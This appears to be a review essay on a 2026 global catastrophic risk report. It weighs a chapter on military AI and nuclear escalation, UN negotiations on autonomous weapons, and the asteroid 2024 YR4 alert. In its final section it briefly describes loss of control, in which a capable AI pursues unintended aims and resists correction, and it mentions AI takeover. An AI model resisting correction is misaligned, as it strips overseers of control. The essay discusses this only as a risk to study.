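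She considers AI in nuclear command and control the gravest danger. An early-warning system could raise a false alarm, or hackers could get into it. AI could also weaken deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack. If better intelligence analysis and missile defence seem to threaten that ability, a government has a reason to fire early in a crisis. This danger would exist even if the AI worked perfectly, and might then be worse.

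Wilfred Wan, who directs the programme on weapons of mass destruction at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, disagrees with her about priorities. In the same report, he calls AI in nuclear command an important topic but finds the growing overlap between conventional and nuclear forces arguably more concerning. His example is a June 2025 attack in which Ukrainian drones, probably trained with AI, damaged over 40 Russian strategic bombers. He writes that the outcome could have been catastrophic if Russia had understood the attack as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. The example supports his ranking because the danger did not involve AI in nuclear command.

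Garcia's other large concern is accountability. The laws of war require people to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, and they assume that a human makes these judgements. If an officer approves a strike within seconds, on a software recommendation whose basis nobody can reconstruct, it is unclear whether to blame the officer, the developer or the ministry that bought the software. Garcia insists that responsibility must stay with humans. The problem is serious, but it does not lead to a global catastrophe on its own, and a report on global catastrophic risk needs to explain the connection better than she does.

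The chapter also gives little evidence. Garcia calls machine-learning systems "inherently unreliable", but she gives no error rates and no case in which a decision support system caused an unwanted escalation. Tired officers and older software also make mistakes, so AI should be judged by whether it makes more of them, or worse ones. She estimates neither a probability nor a number of deaths, the two quantities in Szombatfalvy's definition of risk. Her point about time is her strongest, because having less time for judgement is dangerous even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the people it advises.

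### Negotiations on military AI

Garcia describes three diplomatic processes. In Geneva, a UN group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. All the major military powers take part, but the group works by consensus, so one objection can stop it. Its members have not agreed on what counts as meaningful human control of a weapon, or on how the laws of war apply to decision support systems.

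Middle powers and small states instead held summits on responsible military AI in 2023 and 2024, which produced voluntary principles. More than 50 states have endorsed a separate political declaration, which carries no penalty for states that break it.

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and one on military AI a year later. Garcia reports 164 votes in favour of the first and 165 to 2 for the second, but these are the votes in the First Committee, where states vote on disarmament drafts before the full Assembly does. The Assembly adopted the first by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the second by 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. The error doesn't change her argument, since the majorities are still very large. However, Russia voted against both resolutions, and neither is binding.

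The Geneva group had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, "without prejudging its nature", before a review conference in November 2026. That wording leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Both the United States and Russia have resisted a binding instrument.

Even binding rules on autonomous weapons might do little about decision support systems, Garcia's main subject, because these systems leave the final step to a person. Rules that only require a human decision before each attack would allow a commander to approve a machine's recommendations every few seconds.

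She calls for permanent institutions, a permanent dialogue that includes companies, greater transparency, legal accountability, technical safeguards, and measures that build confidence between rivals. She wants developers to follow "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage. She does not rank these proposals or say which states would accept them. Transparency looks especially hard to achieve, since by her own account countries closely guard their AI capabilities. She also omits the obvious first step, a mutual promise by the nuclear powers that only humans will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

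Wan's suggestions are more practical and don't require governments to reveal their software. He proposes hotlines, advance notice of certain operations, and talks in which rivals tell each other which actions they would regard as escalation.

### The asteroid alarm

In the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 risk report, Romana Kofler of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs uses the asteroid 2024 YR4 to show how the asteroid procedure works. A telescope station in Chile reported the asteroid on 27 December 2024. Observatories around the world tracked it, and three centres independently calculated its orbit. By 29 January 2025, the centres put the probability of an impact in December 2032 at 1.3 per cent.

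That was above the 1 per cent threshold at which the International Asteroid Warning Network notifies the UN, which then informs all member states. It was the first such notification. A second group, of space agencies, considers how to deflect an asteroid if it is larger than 50 metres and has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years. It met and decided it was too early to plan a mission. The probability peaked at 3.1 per cent and, after more observations, fell to 0.004 per cent on 24 February. If an impact had remained likely, governments would have had at least one method to try, because in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes.

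The foundation's managers are right that climate tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system shifts, often irreversibly) have no such alarm, but the contrast needs two qualifications. First, the asteroid 2024 YR4 is about 60 metres across and could have caused severe damage up to 80 kilometres from the impact, enough to destroy a city but far from enough to kill a tenth of humanity. On the report's own scale, only asteroids larger than a kilometre threaten civilisation, and astronomers have found more than 96 per cent of those. Second, the 1 per cent threshold only obliged people to share information and hold meetings, not to pay for a deflection.

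Asteroids suit a fixed threshold unusually well. The possible impact has a date, the laws of motion give a probability that independent teams can check, and a few weeks of observation often settle whether the asteroid will hit. Estimates of the chance that an ocean current will collapse depend heavily on the model, and certainty may come only when it is too late. Still, governments could agree to meet and examine their options whenever a scientific panel puts that chance above 1 per cent, which would cost about as little as the asteroid procedure. A similar threshold for military AI is much further off, because the chapter gives no probability on which to base one.

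### Whether the focus is too narrow

Garcia does not discuss the loss of control over general-purpose AI, where a capable system pursues aims its developers did not intend and resists correction. There are decent reasons to concentrate on military AI instead. Armed forces already use it. Nuclear weapons exist, and it is easy to understand how a false alarm could lead to their use, so the argument needs few assumptions about future technology. Governments and military commands would have to act, and they already have places to negotiate, so this focus is a natural choice for a foundation that works on global governance. Diplomats may also be more willing to discuss human control of weapons than superintelligence.

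These reasons justify a chapter on military AI, but they don't justify making it the only chapter on AI. A bad targeting recommendation can kill many people, but it causes a global catastrophe only if it helps start a very large war, most plausibly a nuclear one. The AI chapter is therefore largely a second chapter on nuclear war. Loss of control is a separate danger that could begin in a company's data centre with no army involved. It calls for measures that an agreement on autonomous weapons would not provide, such as tests before release and limits on what developers may build. Garcia herself observes that private companies create most military AI and that civilian systems are easy to adapt for war, which is a good reason to look at the general technology as well.

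The omission also fits badly with Szombatfalvy's complaint that scientific reports concentrate on the most likely outcome and neglect the extreme one. Loss of control is less conjectural now than in 2016, when the Oxford authors included AI takeover, because general-purpose AI has since become far more capable. Its probability remains disputed, but by his reasoning that doesn't justify ignoring it. Lack of space doesn't explain the omission either, since the report gives four pages to an article about a 60-metre asteroid that will miss Earth.
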